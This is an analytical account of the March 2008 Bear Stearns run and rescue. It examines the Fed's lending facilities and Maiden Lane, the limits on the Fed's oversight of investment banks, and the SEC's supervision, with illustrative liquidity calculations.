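The facility lent securities because repo lenders still wanted Treasuries but no longer wanted mortgage bonds. An investment bank could swap mortgage bonds for Treasuries at the Fed, then use the Treasuries to borrow cash. Dudley provisionally assumed an 8 percent haircut on top-rated mortgage securities without government backing, so $100 of them would bring in $92 of Treasuries. In his survey, the average overnight haircut on Treasuries was 0.3 percent, so $92 of Treasuries would raise about $91.70 in cash.

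But the announcement by the Federal Reserve (2008) set the first auction for March 27, more than two weeks away. Under the plan the committee had approved, dealers would have to wait until April 3 to swap mortgage securities that lacked government backing. Many investors assumed the Fed had designed the facility for Bear Stearns and worried about the delay. An earlier start might not have saved the firm. Upton told the commission that by Thursday some lenders were refusing to lend to it even against Treasuries.

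That same Tuesday, Brian Peters, a New York Fed official, warned Eichner that some hedge funds wanted to transfer their trades with Bear Stearns to other firms, so that Bear Stearns "steps out." These trades were derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and the hedge funds could lose money on them if Bear Stearns failed.

The SEC received the warning from an agency that did not supervise Bear Stearns. The warning concerned hedge funds' trust in the firm, which the pool did not measure. A hedge fund looking for a new counterparty has lost trust in its old one, even if the old one loses no cash that day. Bear Stearns's hedge fund customers had been moving their business elsewhere since the start of the year, and Renaissance Technologies, one of the largest, had withdrawn completely.

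One refusal became widely known. Hayman Capital, a Texas hedge fund, wanted to close a small derivatives position with Goldman Sachs by transferring its side to Bear Stearns, which had made the best offer. Such transfers were routine, but Goldman declined by email on Tuesday. It agreed the next morning, after the fund asked why, but by then the story was spreading that Goldman would not take Bear Stearns as a counterparty.

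### Wednesday: the Fed asks about liquidity

On Wednesday, Jim Embersit of the Federal Reserve Board asked the SEC about Bear Stearns's liquidity. The SEC told him how much cash the firm had, which was well below Monday's level, and said the firm could still finance all its bank loans and most of its shares through repo. According to Embersit's summary, the SEC also said the firm had suffered "no notable losses" and its capital position was "fine."

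This was correct by the SEC's own measures. The SEC estimated the group's capital ratio at 13.5 percent at the end of February, well above the 10 percent threshold. It also estimated that on March 14, when the firm already depended on a Fed loan, each of the firm's two American broker-dealers had over $2 billion more capital than the rules required. But Paulson later told the commission that Bear Stearns had both a liquidity problem and a capital problem. The capital ratio depended partly on the firm's own valuations of mortgage securities that few people were buying, so it could not show whether he was right.

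The fall in cash was the more urgent part of the answer to Embersit's question about liquidity. The SEC was reassuring in public too. Cox told reporters that week that his agency had "a good deal of comfort about the capital cushions at these firms."

After business closed on Wednesday, large money market funds, including Fidelity's, told Bear Stearns that they might not renew some of their loans the next day. The SEC considered the amounts "very manageable" but recognized that the withdrawals would look bad. Alan Schwartz, the firm's chief executive, called Geithner, the head of the New York Fed, that night to ask whether the Fed could be flexible if repo lenders withdrew. So Geithner learned of the threat from Bear Stearns itself, a day before the SEC told the Fed that the firm was failing.

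### Thursday night: examiners at Bear Stearns

Derivatives counterparties, hedge fund customers and repo lenders withdrew on Thursday. Executives warned the board that the firm might not have enough cash to meet its needs. That evening, Bear Stearns told the SEC that it would not be able to operate normally on Friday. Schwartz asked Dimon for a credit line, but Dimon refused to lend without government support because JPMorgan already had large mortgage holdings.

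The SEC then told the Fed and the Treasury on a conference call that Bear Stearns could not meet its obligations and had concluded that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning. The SEC agreed, and its staff planned to spend the night discussing with the firm what kind of filing to make. Geithner (2008) recalled the call three weeks later in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*.

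The New York Fed sent a team of examiners to look at Bear Stearns's books. Other officials tried to work out how a default would affect the financial system. At 5 a.m. they joined a call with the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury to decide what to do.

Much of what the officials needed to know was not in the firm's books. Geithner feared that derivatives counterparties would suddenly lose the protection they had bought from Bear Stearns and rush to replace it while selling the collateral they held. Bernanke later stressed the repo market, where lenders would have dumped their collateral and cut off other borrowers. To judge these dangers, the Fed needed to know who was lending to Bear Stearns and who depended on its contracts. Daily figures for the pool would have given the Fed an earlier warning, but would not have shown who these lenders and counterparties were.

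### Friday: a loan for the weekend

The Fed lent the money to JPMorgan, which lent it on to Bear Stearns. JPMorgan could already borrow from the Fed and, as Bear Stearns's clearing bank, knew the collateral. The loan was non-recourse, so if Bear Stearns failed to repay, the Fed could take the collateral but could not demand the money from JPMorgan. The Fed therefore bore the risk of lending to Bear Stearns.

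The loan was meant to keep Bear Stearns open until the weekend, while it looked for a buyer and officials prepared for a default. But the rating agencies downgraded the firm on Friday, and customers left faster. After the markets closed, Paulson and Geithner told Schwartz that the loan would not be available after the weekend, so he had to find a buyer before Asian markets opened on Sunday night.

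The Fed got its money back on Monday, March 17, with nearly $4 million in interest, but by then it had agreed to a much larger loan.

### The sale and Maiden Lane

Several firms looked at Bear Stearns over the weekend, but only JPMorgan was willing to buy all of it and stand behind its short-term debts. On Sunday morning, JPMorgan's executives told the New York Fed that they had become much more worried about the risks the bank would take on. The Fed had no authority to buy shares in either firm, and Geithner testified that it was not prepared to guarantee Bear Stearns's debts. The Fed could lend against collateral, so it agreed to lend $30 billion against a portfolio of Bear Stearns's assets, mostly mortgage-related securities. In return, JPMorgan immediately guaranteed Bear Stearns's short-term obligations.

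The final terms, settled on March 24, protected the Fed somewhat better. A new company, Maiden Lane, would hold the $30 billion portfolio. The New York Fed would lend it $29 billion for up to ten years, and JPMorgan would lend it $1 billion and take the first $1 billion of losses. Ignoring interest, if the portfolio eventually brought in $26 billion, JPMorgan would lose its whole $1 billion and the Fed would lose $3 billion.

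The $30 billion figure was Bear Stearns's own valuation from March 14. The Fed had first sent examiners to the firm only on the night of March 13, and it was lending for up to ten years based on the firm's prices. Geithner thought the loan's long term was perhaps the most important protection, because the Fed would not have to sell the securities in a falling market.

JPMorgan first offered $2 a share for Bear Stearns. The shares had traded at $70 a week earlier and were valued at $84 in Bear Stearns's last annual accounts. The low offer does not prove that the accounts were wrong, because JPMorgan was buying in a hurry and taking on Bear Stearns's debts. The government also influenced the price. According to the minutes of Bear Stearns's board, JPMorgan had considered paying more, but "the government would not permit a higher number" because of moral hazard. JPMorgan later raised its offer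 to $10 to ensure that shareholders would approve the sale.

Dudley told the committee on March 18 that the low price had led investors to question the accounts of other investment banks, which also depended on repo.

### Lending to the other dealers

The Fed had prepared for this on Sunday by creating the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF). Like the TSLF, it relied on Section 13(3), but it was simpler and faster to use.

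| | TSLF | PDCF |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 11 | March 16 |
| First loans | From March 27 | From March 17 |
| What the Fed lent | Treasury securities | Cash |
| Length of each loan | 28 days | Overnight |
| Collateral | Treasuries, agency securities and top-rated mortgage securities | A broad range of investment-grade securities |
| How dealers borrowed | Weekly auctions | Through their clearing banks, when they needed to |

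Dudley called the Fed the "tri-party repo customer of last resort." He explained that a clearing bank might refuse the morning unwind if it feared that lenders were about to leave, and that lenders who expected a refusal would hesitate to renew. By his reasoning, a clearing bank can safely return the cash if it knows that the Fed will replace any missing lenders that evening. The lenders then have less reason to leave, and the dealer may never need to use the Fed's facility.

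Eight days earlier, Dudley had concentrated on dealers as lenders, who were demanding more collateral from hedge funds. Now he mainly described them as borrowers, and the clearing bank was central to his account. The Fed's staff probably knew how the unwind worked before Bear Stearns failed, but nobody had explained to the committee on March 10 that the unwind could bring down a dealer.

The first day, Monday, was encouraging. The large money market funds renewed their repo loans to the remaining investment banks. Lehman Brothers' shares fell 19 percent, but the cost of insuring its debt against default fell slightly. Dudley thought both moves made sense, because investors had learned that an investment bank's shares might be worth very little and that the Fed would now lend to one that ran short of cash.

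Geithner warned the committee on March 18 that the Fed might still end up financing a lot of weak collateral. Tri-party repo had come to finance collateral well beyond the securities the Fed normally accepted, and some of that collateral might need another source of funding even if confidence returned. He wanted the facility reliable enough to reassure lenders, but not so attractive that dealers would turn to it first.

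On March 17, the day the facility opened, the New York Fed also sent examiners into the other large investment banks at the SEC's request.

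## Did the Fed lack the right to look, or choose not to?

On March 12, 2008, a Fed official had to ask the SEC how much cash Bear Stearns held. Five days later, Fed examiners were inside the other large investment banks. The law had not changed, but the SEC had invited the examiners, and the firms could now borrow from the Fed. If an invitation was enough, it is unclear why the Fed had not sought one earlier. But the invitation did not give the Fed a legal right to examine the firms, and officials spent the next few months asking Congress for new powers.

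### The case that the law stood in the way

One explanation is that Congress had given one agency the power to lend to investment banks and another the power to collect their data. Senator Charles Schumer complained at a hearing on April 3, 2008, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Financial Regulators* (2010), that the Fed was responsible for the soundness of the financial system but had "no jurisdiction over investment banks."

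The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 reinforced this division. It let commercial banks, securities firms and insurers combine in one group, with the Fed supervising the parent company. But it required the Fed to rely as far as possible on the reports that a group's securities arm already sent to the SEC. The Fed could examine the securities arm itself only on limited grounds, such as reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a material risk to a bank in the same group. The Fed also could not set capital requirements for a securities arm that met the SEC's.

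These limits applied only to groups that the Fed supervised, so the Act did not reduce the Fed's access to Bear Stearns. It may still have influenced the Fed's habits, since Congress had told the Fed to defer to the SEC on securities firms even within groups that the Fed supervised.

A large part of the financial system was outside the Fed's reach. In early 2007, the five investment banks had combined assets of $4 trillion, compared with just over $6 trillion at the five largest bank holding companies. Geithner (2008) used these figures in a June speech, *Reducing Systemic Risk in a Dynamic Financial System*, to show how much activity had moved outside traditional banking. He complained that the Fed had "broad responsibility for financial stability not matched by direct authority," and that the regulatory structure risked "large gaps in our knowledge and authority."

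Several officials proposed ways to close the gaps that summer. Paulson's proposal appears in the blog post *Fed Must Be Given Powers as Market Stability Regulator Says Treasury Chief* (Hamilton, 2008). Bernanke presented his to a House committee on July 10, in testimony published as *Regulatory restructuring* (Bernanke, 2008). Cox testified two weeks later, and the SEC Office of Inspector General quotes his list of desired powers.

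| Official | Month in 2008 | Powers he asked for | Who would get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geithner, New York Fed | June | Stronger supervision of large banks and investment banks under one framework; oversight of payment systems | The Fed in "a central role," working with other supervisors |
| Paulson, Treasury | June | Access to information from complex financial firms; power to reduce risks to the system before a crisis | The Fed |
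| Bernanke, Federal Reserve Board | July | Compulsory supervision of investment bank groups; explicit oversight of important payment systems | An unnamed regulator for the groups; the Fed for payment systems |
| Cox, SEC | July | Compulsory supervision of investment bank groups, including power to set capital and liquidity standards, restrict a weak firm's business and share information | The SEC |

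Of these proposals, only Paulson's explicitly included having the Fed get information from firms. The others were mainly about who should set and enforce standards. The two are related, because an agency that can examine a firm will also learn about its funding, but a lender can need a firm's figures without needing to regulate it. Agencies also have an interest in blaming a failure on missing powers, so their requests for more power are not strong evidence that a lack of power caused it.

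Cox testified on April 3 that Bear Stearns had highlighted "the statutory supervisory gap in this area." He went on to discuss how the government should deal with a failing investment bank. A 1991 law had set up a procedure for failing commercial banks, but investment banks had no equivalent. His phrase was therefore not an admission that nobody had the authority to watch Bear Stearns, though it can sound like one.

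Cox did not think the separation of lender and supervisor was a flaw. In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee, he compared the Fed to an ordinary lender, which does not normally supervise or manage its borrowers but has a strong interest in monitoring their health. The SEC's auditors cited the same separation as a reason for the SEC to coordinate more closely with the Fed. This supports sharing data, which the two agencies could do without an act of Congress.

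The legal explanation is more persuasive when a firm does not want to cooperate. A firm that shares its figures voluntarily can stop when they get worse, which is when a lender most needs them. Bernanke made a similar point in July, noting that the SEC's supervision of investment bank groups rested on a voluntary agreement. A legal right to the data would have let the Fed insist. But the lack of that right matters for Bear Stearns only if the Fed asked for the figures and somebody refused.

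### The 1992 decision to stop watching

The New York Fed had once watched its primary dealers much more closely. Its staff checked whether the dealers met certain Fed standards and regularly inspected them on site. In January 1992, the New York Fed announced that it would end this "dealer surveillance." The announcement, *Administration of Relationships with Primary Dealers* (1992), gives two reasons for a wider set of changes to the dealer system.

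The first was the automation of Treasury auctions and the Fed's own trading, which would eventually let the Fed deal with more firms. The Fed dropped a rule that each dealer had to handle at least 1 percent of the dealers' total customer business, because the rule could keep new firms out.

The New York Fed called the second reason more important. Its standards for choosing dealers had given the public the impression that it was "in effect the regulator of the primary dealer firms." The designation also had "franchise value," meaning it raised a firm's standing in the market. The New York Fed wanted to correct the impression that it was the dealers' regulator, and stated that it did not have formal regulatory authority over them, "nor has it ever had."

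This came during a series of reforms after Salomon Brothers, a primary dealer, admitted in 1991 to submitting false bids in Treasury auctions. A firm the Fed had approved had broken the rules of the market the Fed was supposed to know best, so the Fed may also have wanted to make clear that it did not vouch for primary dealers.

From then on, the New York Fed intended to check its dealers the way "any reasonably well-informed and responsible firm" would check a trading partner. It still expected periodic reports on their capital. A dealer that was a securities firm needed at least $50 million of regulatory capital and had to stay above the SEC's or Treasury's warning levels. If no such standard covered the dealer's parent company, the New York Fed would also look at the parent's capital. The policy set no liquidity requirement. A revised version took effect only in January 2010, so the 1992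 policy still applied when Bear Stearns failed.

The New York Fed was satisfied that it could protect itself from losses without surveillance. This was reasonable for a trading partner, because the Fed could ask for collateral and suspend a dealer whose capital fell too low. But a firm turns to a lender of last resort when everyone else has stopped lending to it, and refusing to lend then may do the most damage. The policy treated the Fed only as a trading partner, although weeks earlier, in December 1991, Congress had made it easier for the Fed to lend to securities firms in an emergency.

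### Does watching a firm promise to save it?

Many people argue that a central bank should keep its distance from securities firms because supervision implies a guarantee. If the Fed inspects a firm and lets it keep operating, lenders may assume that the Fed considers it sound and will help if it runs short of cash, so they charge it less interest. The firm in the earlier examples borrows $19 billion through repo. If its lenders accept a rate 0.1 percentage points lower because they expect a rescue, it saves $19 million a year, almost 2 percent of its $1 billion of capital. It receives this subsidy even if it never borrows from the Fed.

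This argument is not stated outright in the 1992 policy, which mentions the public's impression and the value of the designation, but not rescues or moral hazard. The guarantee argument would explain why the impression was a problem, but so would the risk of being blamed for another scandal like Salomon's.

Critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from the link between watching and responsibility. They returned to the 1992 decision after MF Global, a broker that the New York Fed had accepted as a primary dealer, collapsed in 2011. *MF Global & NY Fed—Part 2* (2011), a blog commentary, pointed out that the New York Fed chose its dealers and set the terms of admission, so it did not need Congress's permission to watch them. The next part, *MF Global & NY Fed* (2011), agreed that surveillance is "an assumption of a responsibility." The commentary also asked why, when the New York Fed appointed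 a dealer, it did not publicly repeat its warning about what the designation meant. With a prominent warning, the Fed might have been able to collect information while telling lenders not to rely on its surveillance, though lenders may not believe such warnings about a very large firm.

Fed officials still worried in 2008 about creating expectations. The committee asked Geithner in writing whether the Fed should be able to buy shares in private companies. He answered that this power could make people expect more interventions and so add to moral hazard. But Bernanke argued in his written answers that the effects of the moral hazard created by access to Fed loans "must and can be mitigated through prudential supervision and regulation." According to RTTNews, he later defended the Fed's role in overseeing banks of all sizes partly by arguing that it improved the Fed's lending to them.

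The two positions depend on different assumptions about rescues. Supervising a firm may create a false hope of rescue, so not supervising it helps if the government really will let the firm fail. But if the government will step in anyway, a lack of supervision only leaves it less prepared. The Fed lent to Bear Stearns in March 2008 even though it had not supervised the firm.

Market prices offer some evidence that the implied guarantee would have been weak. Bernanke told the committee that, after the rescue, investors were still paying substantial premiums to insure against the failure of most major American financial institutions. So even a rescue had not convinced them that the Fed would save the next firm. A weekly or daily report to the Fed would presumably have been a much weaker signal, especially if every dealer had to send one. This does not rule out a gradual effect over many years,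 but it makes the guarantee argument a poor reason not to collect basic figures.

### What the Fed could have asked for

The New York Fed had some leverage over Bear Stearns through its primary dealer arrangements. Dealers already had to give the Fed's traders useful market information, and the Fed could drop a dealer for at least six months if it failed to do so. The Fed had noted that dealers valued the designation. It could probably have added a report on the parent company's cash and repo borrowing to the conditions for keeping it, as it had added capital standards in 1992.

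Enforcing such a condition would have been harder in a crisis. If the New York Fed had dropped Bear Stearns in early 2008 for withholding its liquidity figures, lenders would have guessed the reason and might have withdrawn their funding. The 1992 policy addressed a similar danger by stating that dropping a dealer for poor trading performance would imply nothing about its financial strength. Introducing the requirement for all dealers in a calm year would have been much less risky, but few people at the Fed saw a reason to ask for the figures in the calm years before the summer of 2007.

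The Fed might also have learned about Bear Stearns's funding through the clearing banks. Its examiners at JPMorgan's parent company did not need authority over Bear Stearns to ask how much the bank lent the firm during the day, what collateral backed those loans and what would happen if lenders did not return in the evening to replace them. These questions concerned a risk to JPMorgan, so they fell within even a narrow view of bank supervision.

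On March 27, 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Fed had access to the clearing banks' data on repo financing and the SEC did not. The Senate Banking Committee asked Cox about this in a written question. He did not dispute it and said the two agencies were working on an agreement to share the information. If the report was right, the usual account of which agency could see what is partly backwards. The SEC had the figures for Bear Stearns's cash, but the Fed was better placed to see the repo borrowing that could drain it.

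"Access" could mean that the Fed received the data regularly or only that it could ask for them. The newspaper was also describing the situation two weeks after the rescue, when the Fed had begun lending to dealers through their clearing banks. Bernanke's July testimony suggests that the Fed's legal authority was weak. He said that for payment and settlement systems, the Fed relied on a patchwork of powers, mostly from its role as a bank supervisor, and on persuasion.

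The simplest step was to ask the SEC. Cox told the committee that the SEC had been in regular and increasing contact with the New York Fed since August 2007, through visits, conference calls and many emails. Staff from the two agencies met at the New York Fed on Wednesday, March 12, to discuss Bear Stearns and other firms. Cox had reason to stress cooperation, since senators were asking whether his agency had been paying attention. But the SEC met both known requests, one about valuation and one about Bear Stearns's cash, which fits his account.

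There is no known case in which the Fed asked for Bear Stearns's funding data and the SEC, JPMorgan or the firm refused. This suggests that the Fed could have learned more without new powers, but it does not show that the Fed deliberately avoided the information. Officials may never have thought of asking for daily figures, because they did not expect to lend to investment banks. Senator Christopher Dodd, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, recalled that he had raised the idea of letting securities firms borrow from the Fed at a hearing shortly before the rescue, and that every regulator on the panel had rejected it.

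The Fed could also have offered access to its loans in return for data. *The First Year*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the Fed "need not wait for Congress to expand its oversight authority." It says that loans become more valuable when cash is scarce, so a central bank can use access to them to find out what is wrong. The essay dates the start of the crisis to August 2007 and argues that officials had more than a year after that to act differently.

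This could have worked for Bear Stearns only if the Fed had been willing to consider lending to investment banks earlier. The firm might have accepted such a deal. Dodd said he had discussed access to Fed loans with Schwartz, Bear Stearns's chief executive, months before the collapse, and regretted that others had not listened. Fisher of the Dallas Fed came close to proposing such an exchange on March 10, but by then it was probably too late for Bear Stearns. The essay also acknowledges that more conditions could add to the stigma of loans and slow them down, both serious drawbacks when a firm has days left.

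### "We have the information we need"

Two of Bernanke's 2008 statements seem to contradict each other. On April 3, he told the Senate committee, "We have the information we need." On July 10, he asked the House committee to consider new legislation on investment banks.

Dodd asked Bernanke whether the Fed had enough legal authority to regulate securities firms or needed more. Bernanke replied that the Fed was working well with the SEC and the firms "for now," and that its loans to dealers were safe. By then, the Fed had been lending to dealers for two and a half weeks and had examiners inside the largest ones. Bernanke was describing that situation, and did not claim that the Fed had known enough about Bear Stearns before March 14.

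He also explained that the Fed could lend to these firms only in an emergency and would have to stop when conditions returned to normal. If Congress wanted to give investment banks permanent access to Fed loans, he said, it would have to consider how to supervise them. In later written answers, he repeated that the Fed saw no need for additional supervisory powers over primary dealers in the near term.

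In July, he again separated the near term from the long term. The Fed and the SEC had just signed the 2008 memorandum and were cooperating under existing law. For the longer term, he wanted Congress to consider making supervision of investment bank groups compulsory and giving their regulator "the authority to set standards for capital, liquidity holdings, and risk management." He did not claim that firms or the SEC were withholding information.

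So the two statements are consistent. In April, Bernanke was satisfied with what the Fed could see while firms depended on its help. In July, he was asking for a system that would continue after they stopped needing it. Together, they suggest that the Fed could get figures without a new law once it was ready to lend, but had no secure right to them in normal times. (Whether the figures it got were good enough is a different matter, and Bernanke had an obvious reason to reassure markets that they were.)

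The Fed also continued to leave much of the work to the SEC. When the committee asked whether the Fed would study what had happened at Bear Stearns, Bernanke answered that the SEC was already doing so and had promised to share its results, and that the Fed would then consider whether further study was needed. The Fed had already agreed to lend $29 billion against Bear Stearns's assets, and no law prevented it from starting its own inquiry. This looks more like a habit of deferring to the SEC than an effort to stay ignorant.

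### Records that could settle the question

According to the 1992 policy, the New York Fed consulted the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Open Market Committee, the Treasury and the SEC. Their memos and meeting records from late 1991 and early 1992 could show whether officials worried that surveillance implied a guarantee, or mainly wanted to avoid blame after Salomon. Any later proposal to restore surveillance would be just as useful, particularly if someone rejected it because of how lenders might react.

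For 2007 and 2008, the most important records are the emails and notes of calls among the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC, starting in August 2007. Evidence that the SEC refused a Fed request for Bear Stearns's daily liquidity reports, or that the Fed's lawyers said it could not ask for them, would support the view that the Fed lacked the right to look. Evidence that the Fed decided not to request the reports for fear of seeming responsible for the firm would show that it chose not to look. If the files contain no discussion of the reports, probably nobody at the Fed thought getting them was part of the job.

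The examination files on JPMorgan's clearing business could show what data the Fed already had. If they contain regular figures on Bear Stearns's overnight borrowing, the Fed had some of the crucial data, and the failure was that its bank examiners did not pass them to the people deciding whether to lend.

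## Did the SEC fail to act, or did everyone watch the wrong number?

The Fed would have gained little from seeing the SEC's files on Bear Stearns unless they contained a warning. In September 2008, the SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency's staff had known about serious risks at the firm for years and had not made it reduce them. The officials who ran the CSE program replied that Bear Stearns had met every requirement, and that no regulator had expected lenders to refuse to lend against good collateral. If the officials were right, the files would have shown the Fed a firm that looked healthy.

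### What the staff had noticed

Senator Charles Grassley asked for the audit in April 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland. He read SEC staff's memos on their meetings with Bear Stearns, so he could check which risks they had discussed and when.

The SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns's mortgage securities before the firm joined the program in November 2005. The firm's holdings had been growing for several years and had at times exceeded its internal limits. The staff also knew that the firm's leverage was high, and by the end its assets were about 33 times its equity. The auditors found no attempt to make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage.

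The memos also covered weaknesses in how the firm measured mortgage risk. In 2006, its risk managers knew mainly about complex derivatives, but its business was shifting toward mortgages. They sat at the same desk as the traders whose work they were supposed to check, and key people left at critical times. Kyle concluded that the firm should have reviewed its mortgage models before the subprime crisis broke in February 2007, and that it had still not finished the review when it collapsed.

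Consultants hired by the firm's board reached a similar view in February 2008. According to *March 2008*, they called its risk assessment "infrequent and ad hoc" and thought its risk managers were badly placed to challenge the traders. Schwartz, the chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that these were not substantial deficiencies. But the consultants had no stake in the later argument about the SEC, so their report makes the auditors' criticism more credible.

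When Bear Stearns applied to join the program in 2005, it showed the SEC proposed scenarios in which mortgage securities lost value. Kyle found no evidence that the firm used them before 2007. In February 2007, Bear Stearns told the SEC about write-downs on the riskiest pieces of its mortgage deals, and SEC staff described a meltdown worse than the firm could have predicted. Yet Kyle found no discussion in the memos of the most dangerous case, in which mortgages lost value and their buyers disappeared at the same time.

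The SEC was also slow to follow up on problems it had found. When SEC staff inspected Bear Stearns for admission, they discovered that its internal auditors did not keep their working papers. Two SEC offices agreed that the firm had to fix this before it could join. The commissioners approved it anyway, and when the firm later said it had fixed the problem, nobody checked. When a different division took over inspections in 2007, the old inspectors thought the open issues were no longer their job, while the new ones assumed the old ones were still responsible.

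Information did not travel well inside the SEC either. A separate division reviewed the firm's public accounts, and its staff did not know what the program's staff collected. That division took more than seven months to send Bear Stearns questions about the annual report it had filed in February 2007, including questions about subprime mortgages. The firm took another four months to answer, and the second reviewer finished with the answers on April 2, 2008, more than two weeks after the rescue. (The division's director replied that Bear Stearns had begun adding details about subprime mortgages to its public filings in October 2007.)

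### "Why can't we make them reduce risk?"

Michael Halloran, a senior adviser to Cox, told the commission that the SEC had enough information and authority to make Bear Stearns cut its leverage and sell mortgage securities. He recalled asking Erik Sirri, who ran the program, "Why can't we make them reduce risk?" Sirri answered, by Halloran's account in *March 2008*, that the SEC's job was to protect customers' assets, not to tell the banks how to run their companies.

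This is one official's memory of another's words, but Sirri's division took a similar position in its written reply to the SEC Office of Inspector General. The division argued that its responsibility was to review whether Bear Stearns measured and controlled its risks properly, not to dictate the firm's business strategy. The program's published mission was broader and called for the SEC to "act quickly" when a weakness at one of the firms might threaten its regulated subsidiaries or the wider financial system.

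The SEC succeeded by the narrower standard of protecting customers. Cox (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets*, told senators that no customer of Bear Stearns's broker-dealers had been at risk of losing cash or securities during the week of the run. He also said that the systemic dangers behind the Fed's decision went "far beyond the Commission's mandate."

Cox later blamed the program's weakness on its being voluntary. But Sirri's division insisted it had always had the authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink its balance sheet, objecting to Kyle's inference that the staff had acted as if they could not require more capital while the ratio stayed above 10 percent. If the division was right about its authority, the voluntary design explains less than Cox suggested, though the staff may still have been reluctant to use a power that could drive a firm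 out of the program.

The required change might not have been enormous. *The Role of Repurchase Agreements and Securities Lending in Distressed Financial Institutions* (Chan, 2010), an undergraduate thesis at New York University, collects the firm's filings, which show total assets of $399 billion in the first quarter of 2008. At 33 times equity, this implies equity of about $12 billion. To reduce the multiple to 25, an illustrative target, Bear Stearns could have raised about $4 billion of new capital or sold about $97 billion of assets. It raised no capital in 2007 or 2008, and the auditors found no sign that the SEC had pressed it to do so before March 2008.

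Some Bear Stearns executives also wanted to reduce the firm's risk. The heads of proprietary trading and stock sales urged the mortgage chief to trim his portfolio, and a former chairman liked to say, "the best hedge is a sale." Early in 2007, the firm could probably have raised capital or sold mortgages without causing much alarm. By the autumn, selling would have meant admitting losses, and lenders might have taken a forced sale as a sign of trouble. The case against the SEC is therefore strongest before the summer of 2007.

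### The SEC's reply

The division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, but called the audit "fundamentally flawed in its process, premises, analysis, and key findings." It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part, and that he had treated informal notes as conclusions. The SEC Office of Inspector General replied that its auditors had spoken with the division's management, including senior officials, at least once a week for five months, and often had not received full answers.

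The complaint about notes is partly fair, because the lack of any written request to cut mortgage holdings does not prove that nobody made one in a meeting. But the division did not say that anyone had, and its argument about business strategy suggests that it did not think it should make such a request.

The division and the auditors also disagreed about leverage. The division argued that the ratio of assets to equity is a crude measure because it treats a dollar of Treasury securities like a dollar of risky mortgages. A limit on the ratio can also push firms to take the same risks through derivatives or separate companies that do not appear on their balance sheets. The auditors replied with warnings from 1999, after the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management. A group of large banks had written that "leverage amplifies funding liquidity risk," and a working group that included the heads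 of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC had made a similar point. The two positions are compatible, because leverage may be a poor measure of how much a firm will lose but still affect how quickly its lenders lose confidence.

The two sides even disagreed about whether the firm's capital ratio had been right. In the summer of 2007, Bear Stearns lent to one of its own failing hedge funds through repo, bearing any loss on the collateral while the fund kept any gain. Kyle argued that the firm should have held as much capital as if it owned the collateral, and suspected that it had held less. The division answered that the capital charges had been well above the requirement and had in effect treated the collateral as the firm's own.

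Outsiders cannot settle this because the SEC removed the relevant figures from the public version of the report on Bear's collapse. A Bloomberg article reposted in Naked Capitalism's *SEC’s Cox Censors Report on Bear Collapse* (2008) reported 136 deletions. The article attributes them to the inspector general, although the headline names Cox. Grassley briefly posted the full text online. According to the article, it described shrinking capital ratios and growing subprime holdings.

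The audit is good evidence of what the SEC knew and did, but much weaker evidence that firmer supervision would have saved Bear Stearns. The auditors did not try to establish why it collapsed, and they wrote that they had no specific evidence that any of the problems they found had directly contributed to the collapse. They also did not visit the firms or recalculate the firms' figures.

### A test that assumed lenders would stay

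Cox explained it differently, testifying that no regulatory model for commercial or investment banks, including the SEC's, had allowed for the loss of secured funding "backed by high-quality collateral." The division compared the standards to flood defenses, saying that regulators elsewhere had required an eight-foot levee and the SEC had built a ten-foot one before "a fifteen foot storm surge" came.

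Bear Stearns's closest supervisors did not see the surge coming. When the SEC's Matthew Eichner visited the firm in August 2007, executives assured him that they would sell down their mortgages once investors returned from their summer holidays. He told the commission that he had been skeptical, and that "thirteen billion in ARMs is no joke," referring to adjustable-rate mortgages. Still, the SEC considered the firm's liquidity adequate for the near term. Eichner admitted that he and the agency had greatly underestimated the chance of a later liquidity crisis.

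The SEC's test measured whether the parent company could go a year without any new unsecured borrowing. The table shows the test's weakness by applying it to Bear Stearns's own numbers for Monday, March 10, 2008.

| Item | $ billion | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity pool | 18 | Published by the SEC, rounded |
| Short-term unsecured debt | 8.5 | The firm's accounts, first quarter of 2008 |
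| Long-term unsecured debt due within a year | 6 | Illustrative |
| Other outflows over the year | 1 | Illustrative |
| Overnight borrowing, mostly repo | 75 | Second-hand estimate; not counted in the test |

The firm needs $15.5 billion and has $18 billion, so it passes with $2.5 billion to spare. It would still pass if the two illustrative amounts added up to as much as $9.5 billion. The test does not count the $75 billion. Chan took that figure from William Cohan's book *House of Cards*. It is an average, so the amount on March 10 may have been different. The firm's accounts showed $98.3 billion of repo in total, presumably including some longer loans.

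Now suppose that each day lenders decline to renew $7.5 billion, a tenth of the overnight borrowing, and that nobody else will lend against the collateral they return.

| Day | Loans not renewed ($ billion) | Pool at the end of the day ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | Short by 4.5 |

After the second day, the firm still has 80 percent of its overnight borrowing and has lost nothing on its securities, but on the third day it cannot pay. The pace in this example is invented, but Bear Stearns's actual pool fell from $18.1 billion on Monday evening to $2 billion on Thursday evening. Hedge fund customers also withdrew cash that week, so the repo run explains only part of the fall.

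The result depends heavily on how much of the returned collateral the firm can use again. If lenders who supplied a fraction *f* of the $75 billion leave, and the firm can borrow elsewhere the same day against a fraction *r* of the collateral they return, it loses $75 billion × *f* × (1 − *r*) in cash, leaving haircuts aside. The $18 billion pool is gone when *f* × (1 − *r*) reaches 0.24.

| Returned collateral that the firm can use again | Share of overnight borrowing it can lose before the pool is gone |
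|---|---|
| None | 24 percent |
| Half | 48 percent |
| Three-quarters | 96 percent |

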